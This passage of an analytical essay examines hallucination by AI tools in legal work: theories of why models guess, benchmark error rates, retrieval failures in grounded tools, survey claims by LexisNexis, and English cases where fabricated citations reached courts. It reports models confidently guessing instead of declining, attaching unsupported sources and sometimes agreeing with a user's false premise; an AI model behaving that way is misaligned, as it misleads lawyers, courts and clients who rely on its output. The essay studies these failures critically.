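One objection concerns how the theory defines truth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in a 2024 version by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a fact is anything that can appear in the source of the training documents. That definition would count a repealed statute as a fact and a sound new legal argument as a hallucination. The 2025 paper allows any division between true and false, but its proofs assume that the training text contains no falsehoods, and legal text is full of rules that were correct when written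 but no longer are. Kalai and colleagues accept that errors in the training text are a further cause of hallucination that their formulas leave out.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the theory also counts any answer with at least one falsehood as a single error. A memo with one wrong date and a memo with ten invented cases therefore each count as one error, although the invented cases would be worse for a client.

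The theory also does not imply that hallucination is inevitable, although some other researchers have argued that it is. Kalai and colleagues note that a program could answer a fixed list of questions and reply "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program would never hallucinate, but it would be of little use to a lawyer with an unusual problem.

The claim about tests is the weakest part. Guessing raises a score when wrong answers aren't penalised, but Kalai and colleagues don't report an experiment showing how much of the guessing in actual models comes from this. Three of the four work at OpenAI, which has an interest in an explanation that spreads responsibility across the field.

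*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of language models that penalises wrong answers, provides some indirect evidence. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, with law as one of six broad subjects. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer doesn't change the score. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), the company behind the test, reported that the most accurate models tended to guess. Even the most cautious model gave a wrong answer, instead of declining, in 26% of the cases where it didn't have the right one. By October 2026, the lowest rate was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, on a revised set of questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026).

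A model that knows more still doesn't necessarily guess less. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 46, so it was wrong on 22%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a guessing rate of 11%, so it was right on about 59% and wrong on about 5%. A lawyer who wants authority for an obscure point would be better off with Gemini, even though it knows less. These results suggest that developers can do a lot to reduce guessing, though they don't prove that tests cause it.

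AI models are more likely to guess about obscure things than about invented ones. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models about little-known research papers and artworks, and about others they had made up. The models were more likely to decline to answer when the item didn't exist. Fan and colleagues suspect that a few traces of a real item in the training text are enough to prompt a guess. If so, a lawyer who tests a chatbot by asking about a made-up case will overestimate its reliability.

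### How often general AI tools get the law wrong

The best-known error rates, now mainly of historical interest, come from *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), in which Dahl, Magesh and colleagues asked four models about US federal court cases. The tasks included stating whether a case existed, giving its citation, describing its facts and naming another case cited in it, according to *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025). Overall hallucination rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2, according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026). The models hallucinated less about prominent cases.

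When Dahl and colleagues asked for a case's main holding, meaning the legal point it decided, they checked whether two of the model's answers contradicted each other instead of comparing them with the judgment. Liu and colleagues later checked 300 of these holdings against Westlaw, a commercial legal database, and could confirm only 42.

Liu and colleagues ran the same 92 requests for legal documents through eight versions of ChatGPT, each of which had been the default for free users. They looked up more than 8,000 citations, about 11 per document, and counted a citation as false if the case didn't exist or if its name and reference didn't match. About 25% of citations were false with the early GPT-3.5 models. The rate fell to 1.23% with the best GPT-4o version of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. That increase is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). The study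 didn't test the GPT-6 models.

Fan and colleagues used a much stricter standard. They took 100 questions on US law from a larger set, which came mostly from an earlier legal test, with the rest modelled on California bar exams. One question was whether a mechanic accused of assault can call a witness to testify that the mechanic had been planning to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. Each model answered each question and two follow-ups, citing a source for every factual claim. An AI judge looked up the sources for up to five claims per answer. A claim failed if its source was wrong or did not support it.

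| Model | Failed claims, no web search | Failed claims, with web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.8% | – |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | – |

A claim could be correct law and still fail because the model attached the wrong source to it, so these percentages don't mean that a third to a half of the legal advice was wrong. On a sample of academic questions, the automated judge agreed with human annotators 88% of the time about whether a source supported a claim, so a gap of two or three points between models means little. GPT-5.2 failed on 46.4% of claims with no reasoning and 25.7% at the highest reasoning setting, while the amount of reasoning made almost no difference for Opus 4.5. Connecting AI to a legal database doesn't eliminate errors either. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an evaluation in which legal AI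 tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries.

Omissions appear only in tests of complete pieces of work. *Legal agent benchmark initial results*, from Harvey, which sells legal AI, scores AI agents on whether they include every fact, conclusion, citation and analytical step on an expert's list. The best model in these first results, Claude Opus 4.7, met every requirement in only 7.1% of tasks, but a single missing point fails a task, so most failures may be minor. On a version of the test run by Vals AI (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 4.17%, roughly what Claude Opus 4.6 had scored in Harvey's first results, but ranked only 40th as of 19 November 2026. That suggests rapid progress, if the two versions are comparable.

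A document can also meet every requirement and still contain made-up information. For this reason, Artificial Analysis's version of Harvey's test, which has 120 tasks in 24 practice areas, gives no credit for work with a serious hallucination, even if it is otherwise complete.

None of these tests uses English law. The closest British evidence is *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), in which the barrister Matthew Lee counts 100 confirmed or suspected false citations and related errors. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of AI-assisted documents without such mistakes. If scarce training data causes the errors, models should make more mistakes about English law than about American law, which has many more published judgments, and still more about the law of Scotland or Northern Ireland.

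### Fewer inventions, subtler mistakes

Fabricated citations are much rarer than in 2023, although the improvement hasn't been steady. Better models also make fewer unsupported claims, but these remain frequent. Fan and colleagues reported the two problems separately only for questions about academic research. With web search, GPT-5.2 gave a wrong reference for 6.4% of claims, but for 51.6% the source did not support the claim. A reader who checked only that each source existed would have missed most of the errors.

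The mistakes that remain in legal documents are probably harder to spot. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, and the median case it cited had more than 500 citations in other documents. For one of the GPT-4o models, the median was only 105. A lawyer may remember what a landmark case decided but will have to read an obscure one. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and this wider choice may produce a better argument but leaves more to check.

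Hicks describes errors that look like ordinary legal writing. In another Harvey test, of AI-written briefs, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped good arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. Such errors seem harder to spot because of how they look, but neither Hicks nor Liu and colleagues measured how often lawyers miss them.

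### How small risks add up

Even a low error rate matters in a document with many citations. Suppose each of 20 citations has a 1% chance of being false, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is false is then 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. At the two rates that Liu and colleagues found for newer models, 1.23% and 6.57%, it would be 22% and 74%. Keeping it below 5% would require an error rate of no more than about one citation in 390.

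Errors tend to occur together, because a model that has learned little about a subject is likely to get several citations wrong, and mistakes can carry over from one answer to the next. Fan and colleagues found that between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation.

Suppose each document has 20 citations and one document in ten is about an obscure subject. Each citation has a 9.1% chance of being false in those documents and a 0.1% chance in the rest. The average is still 1%, but the errors are concentrated in fewer documents, so the share of documents with at least one false citation falls from 18% to about 10%. The risk is 85% for a document on the obscure subject and 2% for any other. Affected documents contain 1.9 false citations on average, compared with 1.1 if errors were independent. Whatever the pattern, an average rate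 of 1% puts a document's risk between 1%, if all 20 citations are false whenever one is, and 20%, if no document has more than one false citation.

When errors cluster, a spot check of one citation also gives evidence about the others. In this example, a reader who picks one citation at random and finds it false should raise the estimated chance that the next one is false from 1% to about 8%, which is a good reason to check the rest. If the first citation is sound, that chance falls only to 0.93%.

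## Whether grounding AI in legal sources prevents errors

In the mid-2026 wave, 81% of respondents felt more comfortable using AI grounded in legal sources, according to LexisNexis. In a grounded system, the software first retrieves documents, and the language model then writes its answer from them and links to them. The share was highest among in-house lawyers, at 88%. Four earlier waves produced similar figures, although LexisNexis described the answers differently.

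| Wave | What LexisNexis reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | "Somewhat or completely confident" using a grounded tool with "hallucination-free" citations | 65% |
| August–September 2024 | More confident using such a tool | 72% |
| August 2025 | More comfortable using AI grounded in legal sources | 70% |
| December 2025–January 2026 | More confident using AI grounded in legal sources | 72% |
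| Mid-2026 | More comfortable using AI grounded in legal sources | 81% |

In January 2024, LexisNexis asked how confident respondents would be using a tool with "hallucination-free, linked citations to the verifiable authority used to generate the response". LexisNexis described the September question in the same words. Because this wording stipulates that the citations are hallucination-free, a lawyer could express confidence in the tool without believing that grounding prevents hallucinations. More surprisingly, about a third of respondents did not say they would be even somewhat confident in it.

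The phrase matches the company's advertising at the time. In *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations*, Wellen, a LexisNexis product executive, recalled launching the product "with linked hallucination-free legal citations". The British version of the article, *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Linked Legal Citations*, omits "hallucination-free" from the same sentence. LexisNexis has not published the questions from the later waves, so it is unclear whether they kept the phrase.

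The figure hardly moved between September 2024 and January 2026, then rose nine percentage points in about six months. That rise is nearly four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance if the question stayed the same. But the figure for in-house lawyers rose only from 85% to 88%, so most of the increase came from other groups or from a change in who answered.

"More comfortable" is also a comparison, so a barrister who distrusts ChatGPT completely and a legal AI tool slightly less could truthfully agree. The 81% figure therefore doesn't show that lawyers think grounded answers are reliable, and it is compatible with 83% being concerned about errors.

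### From the question to the linked citation

LexisNexis' *Fact-checking AI* describes how a lawyer uses a grounded AI tool. The lawyer types a question in ordinary language, such as how to obtain a final injunction, and receives a written answer with links to cases, statutes and commentary. Before the answer is written, the software searches a database and selects passages for the language model to use.

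This removes a major cause of fabricated citations, because the model can copy a case's name and serial number from the database instead of recalling them from its training. But each step can introduce other errors. For *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues asked two commercial legal AI tools when the "undue burden" standard applies in abortion cases. Under this standard, which the US Supreme Court set out in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* in 1992, states could not place a substantial obstacle in the way of an abortion before the fetus was viable. The court overruled *Casey* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* in 2022, so the right answer was that the standard no longer applies. Both tools got it wrong, apparently at different steps.

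The question wrongly implies that the standard is still in force, which a good research assistant would notice before looking anything up. Software can also retrieve material on the wrong area of law. Magesh and colleagues asked whether a court should dismiss a claim over a fatal plane crash, which was a question about negligence. One tool instead retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases.

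Next comes the search. Some systems match keywords, while others convert the question and every passage in the database into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A common measure of closeness is

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

where q is the list for the question, d is the list for a passage, q · d is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |q| and |d| are the lengths of the two lists as vectors. The score is close to 1 when the lists point in the same direction. Nothing in the formula reflects which court wrote the passage or whether a later court overruled it. Thirty years of judgments treat undue burden as current law, and all of them resemble the question. LexisNexis's tool, Lexis+ AI, cited one that described the *Casey* rule, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*.

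Similar legal terms can also have unrelated meanings. Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude" to answer a question about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact by defendants accused of morally wrongful acts. When asked for notable opinions by a fictitious judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, it offered a real case whose claimant was surnamed Luther.

The software passes selected extracts to the model, and an extract can mislead without the rest of the judgment. It may give the losing side's argument, a dissenting judge's view or a description of a law that the court goes on to strike down. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri ban on sleeping on state land as valid and cited the case in which the state's supreme court held it unconstitutional. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test of grounded answers on Canadian case law, includes an answer that presented a minority opinion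 as the binding majority view.

A model can write the wrong answer even when it has the right text. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI gave the old rule in its answer about undue burden, though all three articles it cited discussed the overruling of *Casey*. One even mentioned the overturning of *Roe v. Wade*, the earlier abortion ruling, in its title. Magesh and colleagues suggest that a model may follow its training over the retrieved documents when its training data contains far more text supporting one rule than another.

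Linked citations should allow the lawyer to catch these errors, but they can also give false reassurance. Lexis+ AI listed *Reynolds* with a positive signal from the company's citator. That signal applied only to *Reynolds*, which no court had overturned, while the answer depended on *Casey*. In Westlaw's tool, Magesh and colleagues found statements that relied on overruled cases but had no citation. They suspect that the software omitted citations to cases that its citator had flagged, which would make the least reliable statements the hardest to check.

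A working link is therefore weak evidence that an answer is correct. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could link every answer to the school segregation case *Brown v. Board of Education* and still have "hallucination-free" citations in the sense LexisNexis used. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues for a stricter test of whether the authority supports each important claim. That test also covers authority the tool left out.

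### The 2024 test and the vendors' replies

In a study published in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in 2025, Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions on US law to three legal AI tools, and to GPT-4 without any database, between March and May 2024. They assembled the questions and registered them publicly before the main test, so that they could not choose questions according to how the tools performed. Eighty were general research questions, 70 concerned differences between jurisdictions or changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote a judgment, and 22 contained a false assumption.

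The researchers graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained false information or cited a source that did not support it, and as incomplete if it did not address the question or lacked citations. Another grader independently graded 48 answers and agreed with the original grade 85.4% of the time.

| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
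|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | 20% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | about 17% |
| *Causes, as a share of hallucinated answers* | | | |
| Search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Faulty reasoning | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4. Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate mainly because it left most questions without a complete answer. Among complete answers, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's were hallucinated, compared with roughly 45% for each of the other two tools.

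Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to contain a mistake. If every word were equally likely to introduce an error, a Lexis+ AI answer of Westlaw's length would have a 26% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.83^(350/219)). On that assumption, length could explain about half of the gap between the two products.

Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, objected to the first version of the study because it covered only Ask Practical Law AI, which draws on practice guides written by the company's lawyers. In a statement quoted in LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024), the company said that researching cases and statutes was "not its intended use". According to Magesh and colleagues, Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to the Westlaw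 tool. It granted access after the results came out, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated almost twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

According to Practice Source, Mike Dahn, head of product management at Westlaw, replied that internal tests based on how customers use the tool showed about 90% accuracy. LexisNexis also said its own research had found a lower hallucination rate, Lerner reported for Law360 Pulse. The company nevertheless promoted the study in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024), which advertised that Lexis+ AI was accurate more than three times as often as Ask Practical Law AI. A blog quoted in LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) complained that neither company had published its internal data.

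Westlaw's 90% and the study's 42% could both be right, because Magesh and colleagues deliberately wrote a difficult test. They do not present their rates as estimates for everyday use. The study is strong evidence that grounding did not eliminate hallucinations in 2024, but weak evidence about how often a typical user would have encountered one.

The study is even weaker evidence about the products on sale now, because LexisNexis released a new version of Lexis+ AI soon after the test. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* calls it "foolish and cringe" to use the study against vendors in 2026, while accepting that no tool is free of hallucinations. It also traces how vendors softened their promises. For example, vLex, which makes Vincent AI, replaced "Safeguarding against hallucination" on its website with "Trust but verify".

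The same kinds of error still occur. In April 2026, a US appeals court criticised a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared with CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters's newer AI product. According to LLRX, every case it cited was real, but some quotations were false. A single brief can't show how common such errors are.

### Comparisons with ChatGPT and with lawyers

*VLAIR* (2025), a study by the testing company Vals AI, compared three legal AI tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT, a general tool, and with a group of lawyers who did not use generative AI. In July 2025, all of them answered 200 questions on US law, which law firms had supplied with model answers. One question later proved unusable. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had produced them. Accuracy counted for half of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and presentation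 for 10%.

The legal AI tools and ChatGPT both averaged 80% for accuracy, but the legal AI tools scored six points higher on the quality of their sources. Overall, the four AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. Graders could award partial marks, so 80% for accuracy does not mean one answer in five was wrong.

ChatGPT searches the web by default, so Vals AI was comparing two kinds of grounding. The results suggest that, compared with web search, a legal database improves the citations but not the answers. A US lawyer can find many statutes and judgments free online, and a legal database would probably have a greater advantage on questions that depend on commentary behind a paywall.

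AI tools grounded in legal sources can still get questions wrong. One question was how many US states require hospitals to use a standard application form for financial assistance. The answer was three, but none of the legal AI tools found them all. Colorado had just repealed its law, and ChatGPT identified the two states whose laws were still in force, but it cited only an article about the subject. The lawyers scored 55%. On another question, about selling securities through an unlicensed broker, AI products assumed that the broker dealt in real estate or missed the right provisions, while the lawyers received full marks.

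The AI products' reported lead over the lawyers is hard to reconcile with the rest of the results. Vals AI states that the products did better on 75% of questions, by an average of 31 points, and that where the lawyers did better, they led by an average of nine. Those figures would put AI about 21 points ahead overall, but its lead in the published scores is only five to nine points.

The choice of products is a greater weakness. Vendors could withdraw before publication, so the published results favour tools that did well. At least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were missing, so the test provides no direct evidence about LexisNexis's product. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark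 Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) describes earlier Vals AI results, published in February 2025, for Harvey, CoCounsel, Vincent AI and Vecflow's Oliver. Those results covered tasks such as summarising documents and left out legal research.

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested finished work, which is closer to what a client receives. In the study, 127 law students each completed six assignments, including a client email, a legal memo and a contract. They did two without AI, two with Vincent AI and two with o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering but had no legal database. The researchers assigned the tools at random, according to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025).

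LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports three hallucinations in work done with Vincent AI and 11 in work done with o1-preview. With about 254 assignments for each tool, that is 1.2 and 4.3 per 100 assignments. If the tools were equally prone to hallucinations, and each hallucination occurred independently, a split at least this uneven would still happen about 6% of the time, so the difference is encouraging but not conclusive evidence that grounding reduces hallucinations.

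Both tools improved the quality of work on four of the six assignments, by 8% to 15% for Vincent AI and 10% to 28% for o1-preview. The ungrounded model, o1-preview, also deepened the legal analysis on three assignments. Evidence that either tool improved accuracy was mixed. A lawyer choosing between them would have had to weigh Vincent AI's fewer fabrications against o1-preview's better reasoning, although current products combine grounding with reasoning. vLex and OpenAI provided free access to their tools but did not fund the study.

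### How much depends on the search

In *Legal RAG Bench*, Butler and Butler (2026) provide the clearest evidence on why grounded answers go wrong. They divided an official guide to criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria into 4,876 passages and wrote 100 difficult questions, each based on one passage. They then tested every combination of three search models and two language models on the same source text.

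| Search model | Found the right passage | Correct answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Correct answers, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanon 2 Embedder | 86% | 95% | 93% |
| Text Embedding 3 Large | 52% | 77% | 76% |
| Gemini Embedding 001 | 53% | 75% | 73% |

Changing the search model moved the share of correct answers by about 20 points, while changing the language model moved it by only one or two. A simple formula fits the results well:

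share correct ≈ r + (1 − r)/2

where r is how often the search found the right passage. It gives 93% for the best search model and about 76% for the other two. That is what would happen if the language models almost always answered correctly with the right passage in front of them, and about half the time without it. Other passages, or what the models had learned in training, presumably supplied the rest.

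GPT-5.2 also gave more unsupported answers when the search was worse. The retrieved passages supported 97% of its answers with the best search model and 82% with the worst. Butler and Butler infer that a model makes up less when it can identify a passage as relevant.

Butler and Butler's company, Isaacus, makes the search model that performed best. They worded the questions to share as little vocabulary as possible with the passages, which makes searching harder than it might be for a lawyer who knows the right terms. They have published their data and code, so competitors can check the results.

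Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested two search methods with four language models on 149 questions about the EU's data protection regulation and 168 about a French-language civil code. The share of answers with at least one unsupported claim ranged from 8% to 48%. Neither search method was best for every model. GPT-5 made unsupported claims in fewer answers with a traditional keyword search than with embeddings (20% against 36% on data protection), but GPT-4 made them in more (31% against 20%).

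With keyword search, only 1.5% of GPT-5's claims about data protection were unsupported. But its answers averaged 18 claims, so one answer in five contained at least one unsupported claim.

An unsupported claim can still be true. Das and colleagues also counted only the claims that the evidence contradicted, which lowered the rate for the same system from 20% to 11%, but raised it from 8% to 17% on the civil code. A count that leaves out some errors can't exceed one that includes them all, so the two measures must rest on different comparisons or contain a mistake, and the exact rates may be unreliable.

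Automated grading adds further uncertainty. *CanLegalRAGBench* reports a check of 25 claims that an AI judge had marked as unsupported, which found that the judge had been too harsh on around 40% of them. After correcting for this, the paper gives a very rough lower bound of 8% for hallucinations.

Practising lawyers have judged grounded answers more severely. In *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), experienced US defence lawyers put 100 queries to NotebookLM, a general AI tool that answers from documents the user supplies. Although it had a small set of relevant briefs to draw on, 66% of its answers had problems. The problems included missing legal nuance as well as hallucinations, so the figure is not comparable with the rates above.

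None of these tests used UK law or the current LexisNexis product. Based on their results, a grounded tool will probably cite real sources but still make unsupported claims in a noticeable minority of answers. How often it does so probably depends heavily on how well it searches.

### Does the worry come from the sources?

LexisNexis's inference that lawyers doubt the quality of the "underlying source material" needs three premises:

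1. Most AI tools now link to their sources.
2. Lawyers are still concerned about inaccurate output.
3. Once a tool links to its sources, the main reason left for concern is the quality of those sources.

LexisNexis states the first two but not the third. The claim about links is plausible, but the report gives no figure for it, and links help only lawyers who open them. The survey is good evidence that lawyers are still concerned, but it doesn't support the reported increase since January 2024.

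Grounding AI in legal sources does not reliably prevent errors. In the study by Magesh and colleagues, tools that linked to genuine legal documents still made errors because they searched badly, relied on authority that didn't apply or misinterpreted the documents they retrieved. Butler and Butler kept the source text the same, and the share of correct answers still ranged from 73% to 95%. Lawyers therefore have plenty of reasons for concern even when tools use good sources, and links may add to that concern by making mistakes easier to discover.

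There are no published answers about why respondents were concerned, so the closest support for grounding is a comment from Bhavisa Patel, director of technology products at the law firm Eversheds Sutherland. LexisNexis introduces the comment by writing that trust largely comes down to the source material, but the quoted words are about testing AI output against that material, which would be equally sound advice if every source were perfect.

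LexisNexis has a better case if "source material" means what general AI tools draw on. ChatGPT may link to a blog, an outdated guide or a page about another country's law. About half of the lawyers using AI in August 2025 relied solely on general tools, so many respondents could reasonably have had such sources in mind. Legal AI tools also led by six points in Vals AI's marks for sources, which suggests that the choice of database matters. A well-maintained database can label overruled cases, which might prevent some errors based on them.

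The published figures don't show a connection between lawyers' concern about AI errors and their preference for AI grounded in legal sources, though changes in wording could have hidden one. If doubts about sources were driving the concern, the two should have risen together. Between September 2024 and January 2026, concern rose from 76% to 82%, while the preference for grounding was 72% in both surveys. Over the next six months, concern rose by one point and the preference for grounding by nine.

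LexisNexis could test its conclusion by comparing respondents who use only legal AI tools with those who use only general ones. If poor sources are the main worry, the first group should be much less concerned about errors. LexisNexis asked about both kinds of tool in the winter wave but has not published that comparison.

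## What happens when AI errors reach a court or a client

In England and Wales, a lawyer who puts a false citation before a court is responsible for it, whether it came from ChatGPT, a legal AI tool or a trainee. The usual consequences are public criticism, an order to pay some of the other side's costs, and an investigation by the lawyer's regulator. Deliberate deception can lead to prison. Errors in private advice seldom come before a judge, but a client who loses money because of one can sue.

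### Why the lawyer is responsible

Lawyers' general duties of honesty and competence cover AI output like any other text. The leading English judgment on lawyers' use of AI, the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), lists these duties. A barrister must not knowingly or recklessly mislead the court, and a solicitor must not mislead it, even by omission. Both must work competently and put forward only properly arguable points. A lawyer who cites an invented case may mislead the court, and one who cites a real case for a rule it doesn't support may be making an unarguable point.

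Omissions are harder to punish. Solicitors must tell the court about relevant law, but only if they are aware of it. If an AI tool leaves out an unfavourable ruling and the solicitor never learns of it, she hasn't broken that rule, although her research may still have been incompetent.

The High Court compared using AI to relying on a trainee's work or an internet search. Whoever uses the result must first check it against an authoritative source, such as the government's legislation database, the National Archives' collection of judgments, the official law reports or a reputable publisher's database. The first two are free, so a lawyer can look up most citations without a LexisNexis subscription. The court did not think that telling a chatbot to answer only when it was sure would materially reduce the risk. Holding the lawyer responsible is also practical, because regulators can't discipline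 software.

| Consequence | When it applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public criticism in a judgment | Any breach of duty, though rarely enough alone | Damage to reputation |
| Wasted costs order | Improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct that caused unnecessary costs | The lawyer pays some or all of those costs |
| Referral to the regulator | Likely whenever a lawyer cites false authorities | Anything up to losing the right to practise |
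| Contempt of court | The lawyer knew the material was false, or did not honestly believe it was true | Up to two years in prison |
| Perverting the course of justice | The lawyer deliberately used false material to interfere with justice | Up to life in prison |

A lawyer who honestly but foolishly trusts a chatbot can't go to prison for it, because carelessness alone is not contempt. The judgment describes only one barrister who was imprisoned over a fake authority, and that barrister had arranged the deception deliberately, without AI, and was disbarred in 2008. Courts can also throw out the case. In 2025, a former solicitor appealing against being struck off cited 25 cases that did not exist, and the judge struck out his appeal.

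### Ayinde and Al-Haroun

Frederick Ayinde sought housing from the London Borough of Haringey, which decided that he did not have a priority need. The council did not house him while that decision was under review, and he asked the High Court to rule this unlawful. Haringey Law Centre, a charity, represented him. Sarah Forey, a barrister still in her practical training, wrote the legal grounds.

Forey cited five cases that do not exist. One, *El Gendi v Camden*, had the reference number of a real case about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the Housing Act required the council to house someone during a review, but the relevant section only permits this.

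The council's solicitor wrote on 4 February 2025 that he could not find the cases. The law centre asked Forey for copies several times, but she never provided them. On 5 March it sent the council a reply she had drafted, calling the problem "cosmetic errors" and declining to explain it. The council then applied for its wasted costs.

Mr Justice Ritchie heard that application in April and ruled on it in the High Court case *R (Ayinde) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025). Forey told him that she had dragged *El Gendi* into the document from her own list of cases. He rejected this explanation because the case did not exist. He ordered her and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each and required a referral to their regulators. He could not determine whether she had used AI, so a lawyer can face these penalties without proof of where a false citation came from.

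The matter then went to two senior judges, Dame Victoria Sharp and Mr Justice Johnson, who ruled on 6 June 2025. Forey denied using AI for her research, though she said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without recognising them. She also disclosed that she had cited non-existent cases in a County Court matter and had since deleted her list of cases on a senior colleague's advice.

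The judges thought that either Forey had deliberately included fake cases or she had used AI and untruthfully denied it, and that both would be contempt. Her remark about search summaries suggests a third possibility, that she copied AI output without knowing what it was, which would make her denial wrong but honest. Her lawyers did not directly argue this and offered no evidence for it. At that stage the judges had to decide only whether she *might* have committed contempt, and they concluded that she might have.

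The judges nevertheless decided against contempt proceedings. The facts were too disputed for a summary hearing, and questions about her training and supervision could not be resolved in proceedings against her alone. Her chambers disputed her claim that she had received little supervision. The judges also considered that she was very junior and had already faced public criticism and a referral to her regulator. They warned that their leniency was not a precedent, and referred her to the Bar Standards Board again. They referred the law centre's solicitor to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) because the council had told him plainly in its letters what was wrong and he had done too little about it. They found that his paralegal, who had sent the emails, was not at fault.

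The judges dealt in the same ruling with a second case, in which Hamad Al-Haroun was claiming £89.4m from Qatar National Bank and a related company. He and his solicitor, Abid Hussain, put 45 citations before the court, 18 of them to cases that did not exist. In many of the other 27, the case did not contain the words quoted from it or did not support the point it was cited for.

Al-Haroun had done the research himself, partly with public AI tools, and Hussain had relied on it without checking. One fake decision was attributed to Mrs Justice Dias, the judge dealing with the application. The High Court took this as a sign that Hussain had not known the citations were false, since such a deception was bound to fail if deliberate. He was therefore not in contempt, but the judges called his conduct a "lamentable failure" and referred him to the SRA. A barrister had seen the documents and advised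 against the application without pointing out the false citations. The judges did not refer the barrister because he had not put the material before the court.

The regulators and the Bar Council had been publishing warnings about AI since 2023, but the High Court concluded that guidance alone was not working. It told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures, and warned that it would check at future hearings whether they had.

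### Cases in 2026

The most prominent case of 2026 was the High Court's *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith*, which involved the international law firm Pinsent Masons. The firm had asked for a routine order replacing an insolvency practitioner on several matters. According to Gatehouse Chambers' *The ghost in the machine*, the draft order also released a liquidator from liability, and Judge Mullen asked what power he had to grant that. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Another cautionary tale about AI “hallucinations” in legal research* (2026) explains that a junior lawyer put the question to an AI tool, which made up the text of an insolvency rule.

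The firm sent the invented rule to the court in a letter of 30 March. The junior lawyer also used AI for the firm's second letter, which was meant to explain the first, and it too was wrong. According to the Law Gazette, the judge wrote that the lawyer seemed to have "almost entirely outsourced the thinking process" and that two senior colleagues had failed to supervise. City AM's *Top City law firm slammed for ‘misleading’ AI letters sent to court* reports that the tool had produced a warning to verify the material. Anyone who read the official text of the rules would have seen the error at once.

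SCC Online's *Verify Before You File* reports that Judge Mullen attributed the letters to a serious lack of care rather than dishonesty. *Pinsent Masons Self-Reports To SRA Over Lawyer's Use Of AI* (Beaver, 2026) reports that the judge would not consider contempt proceedings. He intended the ruling as a public admonishment. Pinsent Masons apologised and referred itself to the SRA, which will decide whether anyone broke its rules.

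The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal, which can end a solicitor's career, has been much harsher. In its first case on AI hallucinations, it struck off Abhishek Kumar, a registered foreign lawyer (Rose, 2026, *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT*). Kumar was already before the tribunal because he had been convicted of employing someone who had no right to work. He used AI to write his defence, which contained false quotations and citations. After the SRA's barrister noticed them, Kumar sent a reply that was also written with AI and contained more false material.

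Kumar argued that he lacked the expertise to verify the AI's output, and that *Ayinde* did not apply to him because he was not a solicitor. The tribunal rejected both arguments and said it would have struck him off for the AI errors alone. Two of the cases he cited did not support his propositions, and the tribunal treated these as unarguable submissions. The tribunal was probably this severe largely because he repeated the conduct and showed a "persistent lack of insight", so a lawyer who makes one mistake and admits it promptly is unlikely to face the same result.

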